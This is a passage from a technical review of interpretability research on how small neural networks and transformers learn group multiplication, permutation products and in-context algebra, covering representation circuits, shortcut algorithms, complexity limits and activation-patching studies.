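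*Irreducible representations versus cosets* (2026) later tried to distinguish the two original accounts by training transformers on two groups of 104 elements whose representations have identical traces. It reports that linear probes recovered cosets from the activations no better than would be expected from the representations already in use. However, the probes covered only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets are the same. Apart from the sign, the circuits that Stander and colleagues describe in S5 use subgroups that are not normal, so this result barely tests their account. Also, if Wu and colleagues are right that cosets and representations are two aspects of the same neurons, neither should be expected to add much to the other.

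The two groups differed most clearly in how hard they were to learn. Networks trained on the dihedral group (the symmetries of a 52-sided polygon) generalized in 35 of 38 runs, after about 20,000 epochs on average. Those trained on the dicyclic group generalized in 29 of 38 runs and took about twice as long. Traces alone therefore cannot predict how easily a network will learn a group.

### What training can be proved to find

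The work so far describes finished networks. He and colleagues prove results about training itself for the two-layer network with squared activations described earlier, in which each neuron settles on one irreducible representation. They also prove that the neuron uses very little of that representation. A d × d matrix has d² entries, and a neuron could combine them in any way, but training leaves it with a combination determined by just two vectors. For representations with real-valued matrices, the neuron's three sets of weights become proportional to

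p·ρ(a)u for the left operand, u·ρ(b)q for the right operand, and p·ρ(c)q for the answer.

Apart from two minus signs, these are the weights that Wu and colleagues found in networks with ReLU.

The squared activation also accounts for the matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues left unexplained. Squaring the sum of the two operands' contributions produces the product (p·ρ(a)u)(u·ρ(b)q). If many neurons have vectors u spread evenly in all directions, the average of this product is proportional to p·ρ(a)ρ(b)q, which equals p·ρ(a∘b)q. A layer can therefore multiply matrices even though no single neuron does. Multiplying this average by the weight on c and averaging over p and q in the same way gives the trace score.

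The proof treats training as increasing a single measure of how well a neuron's three sets of weights match. Training could in principle stop at other points, such as a mixture of representations. He and colleagues show that each of these points is either unstable or reachable only from a negligible set of starting weights, so a random start avoids them with probability one.

The theorem relies on an approximation that holds while the network's outputs are small. It also assumes training on the complete table, so it cannot explain generalization to withheld equations. He and colleagues prove only for abelian groups that the representations and phases spread evenly and that the network reaches perfect accuracy. For non-abelian groups, they show high accuracy in experiments. The theorem doesn't imply that p and q come from a small set of vectors that the matrices permute, so it explains the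 representations but not the cosets.

It is also unclear how well it predicts which representations a network will learn. In experiments by He and colleagues, networks tended to learn larger matrices, because random initial weights already contain more of them. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5. The sign and standard representations were the most common, and no network used the 6 × 6 matrices. The ReLU activations and weight decay in those networks may favour circuits that need fewer neurons.

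*Learning words in groups* (Shutman, Louidor and Tessler, 2025) extends the task to "words", which are operations such as a∘a∘b or a∘b∘a⁻¹. They found that a two-layer perceptron with a wide enough hidden layer can learn such operations on every group they tried. In an abelian group a∘b∘a⁻¹ equals b, so the network only has to copy its right operand, but in a non-abelian group the result can also depend on a.

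Shutman and colleagues explain the required width by counting multiplications. Suppose each hidden unit multiplies one number computed from a by one computed from b. The smallest number of such units that can reproduce an operation table is the table's tensor rank. For ordinary group multiplication, this rank depends on how many multiplications are needed to multiply the representation matrices. The textbook method needs eight for two 2 × 2 matrices, but Strassen's 1969 method needs only seven. When they trained networks made of such units, the networks often found solutions as small as the best known methods allow. A network that multiplies matrices may therefore not use the textbook method.

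### Swapping one component at a time

If a network splits an operation into independent parts, it should be possible to change one part of the answer without changing the others. *From Groups to Rings* (Zheng, Li et al., ICML 2026) tested this with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching that replaces only the activations that should encode one algebraic component.

A simple example is the set of pairs of numbers mod 7, multiplied place by place, so that (2, 3) times (4, 5) is (1, 1). The first number in the answer depends only on the first numbers of the two pairs. If a network keeps the two places separate, patching in the activations for the first place from another run should replace the first number in the answer with the one from that run and leave the second unchanged.

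Zheng and colleagues found that at least 97% of interventions had the predicted effect in each of 11 commutative systems. When a network gave a wrong answer, its errors stayed within one component 3.8 times as often as chance would predict. The separation between components appeared at the same time as grokking. The intervention results are stronger evidence than the correlations Chen and colleagues report for multiplication mod 165, because they come from changing the activations.

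For non-commutative groups, the networks matched the algebraic components only selectively. This may partly reflect how the components of a group depend on each other, as well as how the network works. In the example with pairs, every combination of a first and a second number is a valid answer. In the triangle group, however, the 2 × 2 matrix determines the sign, since rotations have determinant 1 and reflections −1. Patching in the sign of a reflection while keeping the matrix of a rotation creates a combination that matches no element, so there is no correct answer to predict. The same problem arises in S5 with the sign and the standard representation.

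Zheng and colleagues also report that non-commutative groups require a larger network, and that sufficiently large networks overcome this threshold.

### Whether small transformers can learn non-abelian groups

*Grokking Beyond Addition*, a self-published report from 2026, found a much sharper divide between abelian and non-abelian operations. It trained one-layer transformers of width 64 on eight operations. The networks reached 100% test accuracy on all the abelian operations, but on the non-abelian groups S3, D5, A4 and S4 they fitted the training data perfectly and failed to generalize. S3 and D5 are the symmetry groups of the equilateral triangle and the regular pentagon, and A4 contains the 12 even permutations of four objects. The report says the networks failed because the matrices these groups require exceed the capacity of a network of that width.

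Small transformers can generalize on non-commutative groups. Sivasankar trained two-layer transformers of width 128 on half of each group's table, or on 30% of the table for multiplication modulo a prime. In 179 of 180 runs, the network reached at least 95% accuracy on withheld equations. Only 40 of those runs used non-commutative groups, but the networks reached that accuracy in all 20 runs on S5 and in 19 of 20 on D16. The transformers that Chughtai and colleagues trained on S5, S6, A5 and two dihedral groups also generalized.

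Depth does not explain the difference. *Irreducible representations versus cosets* used one-layer transformers, as did Yildirim, whose networks reached about 99% accuracy on S5.

Width is a more plausible explanation, but not in the sense that the necessary matrices don't fit. S4, the largest of the four groups, has only 24 elements. A vector of 64 numbers has enough room to give each element its own independent direction for each of the two operand positions, which takes 48. The multiplication also seems small enough. *Differentiable Algebra Discovery Accelerates Grokking via a Non-Fourier Mechanism*, another ICML 2026 paper, shows that 55 product units are enough for the full S4 table. The same kind of count gives these limits for the other groups:

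| Group | Elements | Equations in the table | Product units that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 6 | 36 | 9 |
| D5 | 10 | 100 | 16 |
| A4 | 12 | 144 | 27 |
| S4 | 24 | 576 | 55 |
| D16 | 32 | 1,024 | 53 |

A transformer's neurons are not product units, so these numbers do not directly give the width it needs. But S3 needs very little width by any measure, and the networks failed on it too. A wider network may still be easier to train, even when a narrow one could represent the solution.

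The small size of some tables may be part of the problem. Half of the S3 table is only 18 equations, which a network can easily memorize and which give it little evidence about the rest. The S5 table has 400 times as many equations as the S3 table. Networks can still generalize from small tables. Shutman and colleagues trained perceptrons with 64 hidden neurons on 70% of the S4 table for the word a∘b∘a, and the median test accuracy was 98%. On a dihedral group with 16 elements and only 256 equations, perceptrons with 48 hidden neurons had a median of 92% for the word a∘a∘b, and the best reached 100%.

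Training time also affects generalization. After 12,000 steps, 14 of Sivasankar's 20 D16 runs had generalized. Extending the runs to 20,000 steps raised the number to 19.

*Grokking Beyond Addition* did not vary the width, and its announcement lists widths of 128 and 256 as future experiments. A fair test would train networks of several widths on each group and on an abelian group of the same size, such as addition mod 6 for S3 and addition mod 24 for S4. If networks of width 64 also failed on the small abelian groups, non-commutativity would not be the reason for the failures.

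Some non-abelian groups seem to be much harder to learn than others. *Irreducible representations versus cosets* also trained a transformer on the Heisenberg group mod 5, which has 125 elements and representations with 5 × 5 matrices. After a million epochs on half the table, test accuracy was still about 11%. Shorter runs with more data and stronger weight decay reached at most 15%. Matrix size cannot be the whole explanation, because networks learn S6, which also needs matrices of at least 5 × 5, though they learn it from a far larger table. The Heisenberg group also has 25 one-dimensional representations, which ignore the order of multiplication and narrow each answer to five candidates. A network that learned only these would score 20%, so the networks had not fully learned even the commutative part of the group.

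## Shortcuts in long products of permutations

Most of the networks discussed so far combined two elements at a time. In a product of a hundred permutations, order can matter at every step, so a network that ignores order does much worse than it would on a product of two. But a network can still avoid going through the steps one by one, either by counting or by multiplying neighbouring elements first and then combining the results.

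### What counting can and cannot determine

If an operation is commutative and associative, the product of a sequence depends only on how often each element occurs. A single attention head that gives each of n tokens the weight 1/n can output each element's share of the sequence, such as 0.3 for an element that fills 30 of 100 places. If later layers also receive n, they can convert these shares into counts and compute the product from the counts. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* describes a one-layer transformer that does this for parity, which is whether a sequence of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones. Attention adds up the ones, and the feed-forward layer reduces the total mod 2.

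For S3, the group of permutations of three objects, counting is not enough. Take the triangle's rotation R and reflection S from the earlier examples, and read each sequence from left to right, so that "R S" means rotating first. R² stands for rotating twice. These are all the ways to arrange two Rs and two Ss:

| Sequence | Result |
|---|---|
| R R S S | R² |
| S S R R | R² |
| R S S R | R² |
| R S R S | Identity |
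| S R S R | Identity |
| S R R S | R |

A permutation's sign is also called its parity. The triangle's rotations (sign 1) are even, and its reflections (sign −1) are odd. A product is odd exactly when it contains an odd number of odd elements, so its parity is a commutative summary, meaning that it doesn't depend on the order of the elements.

All six sequences contain two reflections, so their products are even. This rules out the three reflections and leaves the identity, R and R², which is half of the group. Parity can't narrow the answer further, because all three occur in the table.

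In a long random sequence, the three answers with the correct parity are equally likely, so a network that uses only parity is right one time in three. The exact counts help in short sequences (always answering R² would be right for half of the table), but in long ones they add almost no information beyond parity. An order-blind network can reach 75% accuracy on single products in S3 but only about 33% on long ones. In S5, parity leaves 60 of the 120 permutations, and the limit falls from 52.9% on single products to about 1.7% on long ones.

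A second count can account for order in S3. Reflecting and then rotating by R is the same as rotating by R² and then reflecting, so each reflection reverses the direction of later rotations. The network can count each R as +1 if an even number of reflections came before it and as −1 otherwise, then reduce the total mod 3. For R S R S the total is 1 − 1 = 0, which gives the identity, and for S R R S it is −2, which equals 1 mod 3 and gives R. This requires the first count at every position, but the number of layers doesn't depend on the sequence length.

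*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) sketches a similar method for S3 but leaves out the signs. Without the signs, R R S S and R S R S would both have a count of two and get the same answer.

### Replacing many steps with a few layers

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* studies processes with a finite number of states, in which each input changes the state by a fixed rule. A running product of permutations is one example. A transformer could use one layer per step, but then a sequence of 100 inputs would need 100 layers. In this paper, a shortcut is a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the sequence length, and it can be perfectly correct.

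One shortcut works for all of these processes. In the first layer, each position combines its own element with the one before it. In the second layer, it combines that product with the product of the previous two elements, which gives a product of four. Each further layer doubles the number of elements, so seven layers are enough for 100. The method keeps the elements in order but changes the brackets, from ((ab)c)d to (ab)(cd), so it requires associativity but not commutativity.

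An even shallower shortcut exists for solvable groups, which break down into abelian pieces. S3 is solvable, and the two counts above correspond to its two pieces, parity and the rotations. For any solvable group, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute products of any length, though its feed-forward layers may have to grow wider with the length. S5 is not solvable, because its 60 even permutations form a non-commutative group, A5, that does not break down any further. Under an assumption discussed below, the paper proves that no transformer can compute products in S5 at every length if its number of layers is fixed, its width grows polynomially with the length, and its numerical precision grows only logarithmically.

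These results show which solutions exist, and the paper also tested whether training finds them. It trained transformers with one to 16 layers on 19 processes, using random sequences of 100 inputs labeled with the correct state after each input. For every process, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences, even for S5 and A5. Memorization can't explain this, because the networks saw at most a million of a vastly larger number of possible sequences. The S5 results are also consistent with the limit, because the doubling method needs only seven layers at this length and the networks had up to 16. However, training was unstable, and non-abelian groups needed deeper networks.

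The networks did worse when the test sequences differed from the training data. For parity, the researchers trained them on sequences in which zeros and ones were equally likely. In about 99.8% of such sequences of length 100, the number of ones lies between 35 and 65. Accuracy fell when the researchers changed the proportion of ones, and the errors were concentrated on totals that were rare in training. This is what one would expect from a network that counts the ones correctly but has learned which totals are odd only for the totals in its training data.

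Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the positions during training reduced this drop but did not eliminate it. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates its state after each input, had perfect accuracy in both tests. So did a transformer trained to write out the intermediate states and to attend mainly to recent tokens. That transformer takes one step per input instead of using the shortcut.

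### Whether the limit for S5 still holds

The proof that a fixed number of layers is not enough for S5 assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using threshold gates, which test whether a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of ordinary two-input gates can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that multiplying long sequences of elements from any fixed non-solvable group is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so if TC⁰ circuits could do it for A5, the two classes would be equal.

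Two results from the autumn of 2026 changed complexity theory a great deal, but neither settles whether TC⁰ equals NC¹. Aaronson reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long some logic problems take to solve, and then proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. VP ≠ VNP concerns circuits that only add and multiply, and Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that its proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

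A proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ still seems far off. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) improved on decade-old bounds, but only for threshold circuits with two layers. Separating the classes would require ruling out threshold circuits of every polynomial size and every fixed depth. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) still has to assume that the classes differ to show that an idealized transformer, which attends equally to all the best-matching positions, can handle exactly the solvable cases. The limit for S5 therefore still depends on that assumption.

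The same paper introduces StateBench, a test in which a network follows several variables through up to 64,000 updates. In the hardest version, some updates swap two variables. An easier version adds a constant to one variable instead of swapping, so each variable's value depends only on its last assigned value and the sum of later additions. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on 8 to 256 updates, did not fully learn the version with swaps even at those lengths. On the easier versions, their accuracy fell on long enough sequences.

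This looks worse than the earlier result for S5, and a difference in training probably explains much of the gap. The earlier networks were given the correct state after every input, while the StateBench networks were given only the final state. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* also found that transformers may fail on S5 when training includes few of the intermediate states.

Four current language models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) did well when every update assigned a value, but fell to chance on both additions and swaps somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The limit for S5 can't explain the failure on additions, because additions form a solvable group. The models may have failed to learn a computation that their architecture allows.

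### Two procedures for multiplying permutations

Li and colleagues looked inside transformers to see how they compute such products. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for each of the groups S3 and S5, and trained GPT-2 and Pythia (a family of open language models) to give the running product after every element. Some models had already been trained on ordinary text, and others started from random weights.

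Some of the trained networks appeared to use the doubling method, which the paper calls the associative algorithm. The others appeared to compute the parity of the whole product in their early layers, then work out the rest of the answer by a similar doubling process. The paper calls this the parity-associative algorithm. Both types emerged even when runs differed only in the order of the training data.

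The researchers trained two linear probes at each layer, one to read the product and the other to read only its parity. In both types of network, each additional layer roughly doubled the length of the sequences for which the product was readable. The parity probe succeeded from an early layer on in the parity-associative networks, but only at the last layer or not at all in the associative networks. On S3, the product probe in a parity-associative network gave the right answer a probability of one third after about two layers, which is the probability expected from knowing only the parity.

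They also used activation patching. For each sequence, they made a second one with a different first element, ran the network on it, and replaced the activations of the first t positions at one layer with those from the original run. In the associative algorithm, information about the first element moves right as the layers combine longer stretches. With eight elements, the product that includes the first element is at position 2 after one layer, position 4 after two and position 8 after three. Replacing the first t positions should therefore restore the original answer only if t reaches the position that holds this product at the patched layer.

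Once a parity-associative network has computed the parity at the last position, replacing activations at earlier positions cannot change it. If the products of the original and altered sequences have opposite parity, the patched network should therefore get the parity from the altered run and the rest of the answer from the original run. The networks made this kind of error. When the two products had the same parity, the parity-associative networks showed the same pattern as the associative ones.

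| Test | Associative algorithm | Parity-associative algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for parity | Succeeds only at the last layer, or never | Succeeds from an early layer |
| Patching, products of equal parity | Position needed moves right with each layer | Same |
| Patching, products of opposite parity | Same pattern as for equal parity | Wrong parity unless the last position is also replaced |
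| Attention in early layers | No heads that select odd permutations | Some heads attend mainly to odd permutations |

The attention heads in the last row are further evidence that the networks compute parity by counting odd permutations. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones. The highest score was 90.1% in a parity-associative network trained on S3 and 3.3% in an associative one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can rule out a procedure but can't prove that a network uses one, since the real mechanism may be more complicated.

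The researchers found no sign that any network worked through the sequence one element at a time or computed the whole answer in a fixed number of layers. A fixed number of layers can be enough for S3, because a network that has computed the parity at every position needs only the signed count of rotations to finish. The parity-associative networks computed the parity this way but still built up the rest of the answer over many layers.

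Both the associative and the parity-associative networks were accurate at the training length, but the associative ones generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. As length increased, the parity-associative networks began to get the full answer wrong before they got the parity wrong, so the commutative part of the computation was more reliable, and the errors came from combining the remaining information. In a related experiment with five GPT-2 models, Li and colleagues lengthened the training sequences in stages. All five models mastered sequences of 25 elements. The two associative networks could then handle 50 elements without training on that length, but the three parity-associative ones could not.

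The parity-associative networks learned the parity for all 100 positions before they learned the full product, much as the S5 networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned the sign first. The associative networks improved on both together. Model size had little effect on which procedure a network learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two procedures, while Pythia models tended to become associative if they had been pretrained on text and parity-associative if they had not.

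Training on another task first could change which algorithm a model learned. Pythia models that would otherwise have become associative consistently became parity-associative if they first learned to predict only the parity, because they already had a useful intermediate answer when they started on the full task. Models that started from random weights always became associative if they first learned to continue sequences of S3 elements with topic-like statistical patterns. Training first on sequences of random elements had no effect. Li and colleagues do not explain why the topic-like sequences favour the associative algorithm.

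### Normal forms in an infinite group

*Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?* (Grigsby, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an infinite group instead of a finite one. Coxeter groups are generated by reflections, and this one consists of the symmetries of a flat plane tiled with equilateral triangles. Every symmetry can be written as a string of the letters a₁, a₂ and a₃, which stand for three reflections. Two identical letters in a row cancel, and any two different letters aᵢ and aⱼ satisfy aᵢaⱼaᵢ = aⱼaᵢaⱼ.

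Many words therefore stand for the same symmetry. A symmetry's normal form is the shortest word for it, or the alphabetically first if there are several. Given a word, the network had to predict which letters can begin a shortest word for the same symmetry (the left descent set) or which can end one (the right descent set). It was not asked to find the normal form. For a₁a₂a₁, both sets contain a₁ and a₂.

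The researchers trained a transformer with a single attention layer on 30% of the 1,998 normal forms of up to 36 letters, giving it the correct answer after every letter, and tested it on the rest. Over four runs, it reached 100% accuracy on the left task and 99.96% on the right task.

The test set contained less new material than these scores suggest. Every beginning of a normal form is itself a normal form. In one version of the left task, only 2% of the beginnings in the test set were absent from training, and the network got all of those right. In two other runs with different splits, 12.4% and 16.3% of the beginnings were new, and the network got 99.3% and 100% of those right. So it generalized to new normal forms, though the study did not test words longer than 36 letters.

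On the left task, the network gave 44% to 51% of its attention at the end of a 36-letter word to the first six letters. Uniform attention would have given them 17%. This led Grigsby and colleagues to prove that the first six letters of a normal form always determine its left descent set, so a network can answer correctly without following the product past the sixth letter.

Other networks were trained on words with some letters hidden. Accuracy stayed near 100% when only the first five letters were visible, but fell below 70% on the test set when those five were hidden. This shows that the beginning of the word contains nearly all the information needed for the task. It doesn't show that the original network relied only on the beginning, because these networks were trained on masked words. Patching the later letters in the original network would test whether it did.

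The right task requires looking further back in the word. The word a₁a₂a₁a₃a₂ equals a₂a₁a₃a₂a₃, so a₃ can come last as well as a₂. This is possible only because a₁ appears in both first and third place. The network gave more weight to positions an even number of places from the end, and the researchers proved a rule involving the same positions: the second-to-last letter of a shortest word can also come last exactly when two letters at such positions, two places apart, are the same. The attention pattern helped them find the rule, but neither the pattern nor the proof shows that the network checks for such repeats.

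The network did much worse on words that were not normal forms. On the left task with random words of ten letters, test accuracy began to fall at length five. With words that never had the same letter twice in a row, it began to fall at length eight. In both cases the errors grew with position. Grigsby and colleagues conclude that the network had not learned a method that works at every length.

On such words, the first six letters do not reliably predict the answer. The word a₁a₂a₂a₁a₃ reduces to a₃ because its first four letters cancel, and a longer word can cancel far more. The network therefore has to track the product itself, whereas normal forms let it avoid this on the left task. The training sets were also small, with 800 words each. The result for words without immediate repeats may be too favourable, because only 1,536 such words of ten letters exist. A set of 2,000 must therefore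 contain duplicates, and a random split would put many of the test words in training as well.

The group is solvable, so non-solvability does not explain the difficulty. Each element combines a shift of the plane with one of six rotations or reflections, so the two-count method for S3 extends to this group. One part of the network would track the rotation or reflection so far, and another would add up the shifts in the directions set by that rotation or reflection. One attention layer may be too few for this. Training a deeper network on many more random words would show whether the failure came from the architecture or the data.

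## Algebra with symbols whose meaning changes in every sequence

Todd and colleagues reassigned the symbols in every sequence, so their network could not use fixed embeddings to store properties such as a number's angle. The letter k might stand for the identity in one sequence and for a reflection in the next, and its meaning can be inferred only from the surrounding equations. The network developed separate mechanisms for several operator laws. One copies answers as if every group were commutative, although three of the groups in the training data are not.

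### The task

Each training sequence is 200 equations separated by commas. The equations use 16 letters and an equals sign but no symbol for the operation, so "km=t" means k∘m = t. To make a sequence, the researchers draw one or more groups with at most 16 elements in total and randomly assign each element its own letter. They then list random products from these groups, often with repeats. The possible groups are C3 to C10 (addition mod 3 to mod 10) and the non-commutative groups D3, D4 and D5 (the symmetries of the triangle, the square and the pentagon).

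Suppose p, k, m and t stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 in addition mod 4. The sequence might contain "kk=m", because 1 + 1 = 2, and "kt=p", because 1 + 3 = 0. In the next sequence, the same four letters might be split between two different groups, and letters from different groups would never appear in the same equation.

The main network is a transformer with four layers, eight attention heads per layer and 1,024-dimensional vectors. It has a causal mask and rotary position embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between tokens. The mask and embeddings give the network the information it needs to tell a∘b from b∘a.

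The network can answer many questions in this task by copying, because about 45% of new questions have already appeared with their answers after 50 equations, and about 90% have after 200. Todd and colleagues therefore also tested the network on questions for which neither the equation nor its mirror image appeared in the sequence. Accuracy on these stayed low early in training, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The network needed more context for larger groups, with 75 to 100 equations to do well on the smaller dihedral groups and about 200 for D5.

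On C3, accuracy on these withheld questions fell once the context exceeded 25 equations, probably because training included very few questions with contexts that long whose answers couldn't be copied. C3 has only nine products, so in a sequence drawn from C3 alone, the chance that 25 random equations leave out both members of a given mirrored pair is (7/9)²⁵, or about 0.2%.

### Five rules and five test sets

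Several rules can give the same answer, so the researchers built a separate test set for each of five rules. In each set, the context always contains the equations needed to apply that set's rule. The equation in the question never appears earlier in the sequence, except in the copying set. The identity, cancellation and associativity sets also exclude the version of that equation with its operands swapped.

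| Rule tested | Accuracy with 5 equations | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the same equation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copying the mirror image | 92% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Identity | 94% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Cancellation | 57% | 97% | 92% | 76% |
| Associativity | 65% | 60.2% | 56.5% | 40% |

An associativity question requires combining three equations. Given "ab=c", "bd=f" and "cd=h", the answer to "af=" is h, because a∘f = a∘(b∘d) = (a∘b)∘d = c∘d = h. Even the network's accuracy of about 60% may overstate how well it does this. The researchers removed duplicates and mirror images from the test set, but some of the remaining questions may have an easier solution, for instance because one operand is the identity.

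The score for associativity also varied widely between networks. Todd and colleagues trained more networks with different numbers of layers, heads and dimensions. Among those that answered at least 93% of withheld questions correctly, accuracy on associativity ranged from 51.6% to 87.5%. A network with the same dimensions as the main one scored 85.9% in that comparison. So networks can do very well on this task overall without reliably using associativity.

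The researchers also wrote a program for each rule and measured how many questions it could answer. They applied the rules in the order shown below, counted only questions that the earlier rules had left unsolved, and averaged over different context lengths:

| Rule | Ordinary training sequences | Sequences without the equation or its mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the same equation | 67.9% | n/a |
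| Copying the mirror image | 12.1% | n/a |
| Identity | 4.2% | 28.7% |
| Cancellation | 2.7% | 39.1% |
| Associativity | 3.6% | 16.9% |
| All rules together | 90.4% | 84.7% |
| Accuracy of the network | 92.4% | 87.3% |

The figure for mirror images is too high because the program checks only whether the mirror image is present, and in a dihedral group the mirror image may give the wrong answer.

In the last column, identity and cancellation together cover 67.8% of the questions, almost 20 percentage points below the network's accuracy. Associativity could account for most of the difference, but so could partial elimination, because a network that has narrowed the answer to two candidates will guess right half the time.

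### One head copies equations in either order

To find out which attention heads copy answers, Todd and colleagues used activation patching. They saved each head's output at the final equals sign of a sequence in which copying was possible, then inserted it at the same place in a sequence where it was not. The indirect effect of a head is the resulting change in the probability of the first sequence's answer:

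P(answer | head's output replaced) − P(answer | nothing replaced)

One attention head, head 3.6, had an average effect of 0.91 over 200 samples, and no other head exceeded 0.08. It is in the last of the four layers, which are numbered from 0. When the context contains "km=t" and the question is "km=", this head attends to the t in the earlier equation and raises the score of t.

The same head also copies answers from mirror-image equations. If the context contains "mk=t" but not "km=t", the head attends to the equals sign and the answer of "mk=t" and again raises the score of t. Its average indirect effect in this case was 0.48, and no other head had a strong effect. If both equations are present, the head attends to the one with the operands in the right order, so it is still sensitive to operand order.

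The head copies an answer whether or not it is correct. When the researchers added a false equation with the same operands, so that the context contained both "kc=f" and "kc=j", the head attended to and promoted both answers.

In a cyclic group, copying the mirror image is always correct. In a dihedral group it often is not, as a count of the ordered pairs of distinct elements shows:

| Group | Pairs of distinct elements | Pairs that commute | Mirror image gives the right answer |
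|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| D4 | 56 | 32 | 57.1% |
| D5 | 90 | 30 | 33.3% |

Todd and colleagues tested the head on sequences that contained only dihedral groups, using questions whose mirror image was in the context. In 97% of cases, the head most strongly promoted the token it attended to most, but that token was the right answer in only 32.5%, slightly below the range in the table. The exact share of right answers depends on the mix of questions, because pairs that include the identity always commute. Without those pairs, the share would be 10% for D3, 42.9% for D4 and 16.7% for D5.

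This is the clearest shortcut researchers have observed directly inside one of these networks. The head copies the mirrored answer whether or not the group is commutative, even when the sequence contains only dihedral groups. Training would produce this behavior because the mirrored answer would be right about 85% of the time if all 11 training groups supplied equally many of these questions.

The non-commutative groups may also be one reason for the gap between the head's two indirect effects, 0.91 and 0.48. The indirect effect measures the probability of the correct answer, and if some sequences came from dihedral groups, the head was sometimes promoting an incorrect token.

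### Recognizing the identity

In addition mod 4 with the letters above, "pm=m" shows that p is the identity, so the answer to "kp=" must be k. In the network, head 3.1 raises the scores of both operands, k and p. Head 3.6, the copying head, attends to earlier equations that show which letter is the identity and lowers the score of p, leaving k as the answer.

To test the first part, Todd and colleagues collected the last attention layer's output vectors at the final equals sign for 1,000 sequences. Questions with the identity were clearly separate from those without it along the direction in which these vectors varied most, regardless of the letters or the group. The researchers then took 5,000 questions without the identity and shifted their vectors along this direction, towards those of the identity questions. After this shift, the network answered with one of the two operands 99.2% of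 the time and gave both nearly equal scores.

For the second part, they also replaced a random equation in the context with a false one that made one operand look like the identity. When the false equation made the left operand look like the identity, the network answered with the right operand in 96.1% of cases. When it made the right operand look like the identity, the network answered with the left one in 79.6% of cases. Without the push, the false equation usually confused the network. Pushing the vectors away from the identity questions restored the correct answer in 97.0% of cases.

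These experiments are good evidence that transformers learn a general rule about the identity, because the letter that stands for it changes from sequence to sequence. Kvinge and colleagues could not extract a concept of the identity from networks with fixed symbols, but such a concept would have been much less useful in their main experiments, where the identity occurs in 2% of the equations, compared with 19% for C10 and 56% for C3 here.

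The identity rule relies on the operation being a group operation. The equation "pm=m" directly shows only that p leaves m unchanged from the left. In a group, this makes p the identity on both sides, because p∘m = e∘m implies p = e by cancellation. Under the operator ▷ of Chang and colleagues, which returns its right operand, "pm=m" is true for every p, so it gives no information about p. A network that applied the identity rule there would answer "kp=" with k, but the right answer is p.

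### Cancellation as a difference of two sets

In a group, no element occurs twice in a row or column of the operation table. A network can use this to answer a question by elimination, much as one fills in a Sudoku. Take this sequence, again from addition mod 4:

kk=m, tm=k, kt=p, km=

Two sets determine the answer:

- The closure set contains the letters that appear in equations with k or m. Here it is {k, m, t, p}, the whole group.
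- The cancellation set contains the answers that other equations rule out. "kk=m" and "kt=p" have the same left operand as the question, so they exclude m and p. "tm=k" has the same right operand, so it excludes k.

The only letter in the first set and not in the second is t, which is correct because 1 + 2 = 3.

Todd and colleagues found heads in the last layer whose behavior fits the second step. At the final equals sign, head 3.2 places 74.4% of its attention on the answers of equations that share the question's left operand, and lowers those answers' scores. Head 3.4 does the same for equations that share the right operand, with 57.1% of its attention. Unlike the copying head, these heads have to distinguish the operands by position.

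The network also uses the first step to predict an equation's right operand after reading the left one. The right operand could be any element of the same group, and the network gives nearly equal scores to all the letters it has seen with the left operand, directly or through other equations. In 2,000 test sequences, the highest-scoring letters were always exactly the members of the group that had appeared so far.

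Several heads contribute to each set, so the researchers did not patch single heads. They looked for a subspace, a small set of directions within the output of the last attention layer, that carries one of the sets. If h is that output in one run, h′ is the output in a second run and W is the projection onto the subspace, they replaced h′ with

Wh + (I − W)h′

The second run then has the first run's values inside the subspace and its own values elsewhere. They trained W to make the second run produce the answer expected if only the closure set had changed.

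For example, suppose the first run has the closure set {k, m, p, t} and its cancellation set excludes k, m and p, so its answer is t. The second run has the closure set {k, m, t, r} and its cancellation set excludes k, m and t, so its answer is r. Combining the first closure set with the second cancellation set leaves only p, which neither run gives as its answer. A patch that produces p must therefore combine information from both runs.

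With a 16-dimensional subspace, matching the number of letters, the network gave the expected answer in 99.9% of cases without identity questions and 97.5% with them. A second subspace, for the cancellation set, did almost as well without identity questions but plateaued at about 75% with them. Nearly all its failures involved the identity. This suggests that the network answers identity questions through a different mechanism, as the steering experiments also indicate.

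A weakness of the method is that a flexible enough search could find directions that merely edit the scores of the letters, because training W searches for directions that produce the desired answer and the last attention layer is close to the output. Neither subspace could perform the other's function, and searches at most other places in the network failed, which makes this less likely.

### How the network might correct the copied answer

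The model is nearly perfectly accurate on dihedral groups, so something must outweigh the copying head when it promotes a wrong answer. Todd and colleagues write on their project page that the other mechanisms "refine the prediction", but they do not test how. The copying head, head 3.6, is in the last layer, so only the other heads in that layer and the final feed-forward layer can counteract its output.

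The cancellation heads would lower the score of a copied answer only when it is wrong. Suppose the question is x∘y and the answer to its mirror image, y∘x, is z. If z is the wrong answer to x∘y, it must still occur once in the row of x, with a different right operand, and once in the column of y, with a different left operand. Seeing either of those equations in the context is enough to rule out z. If z is the right answer, no equation rules it out.

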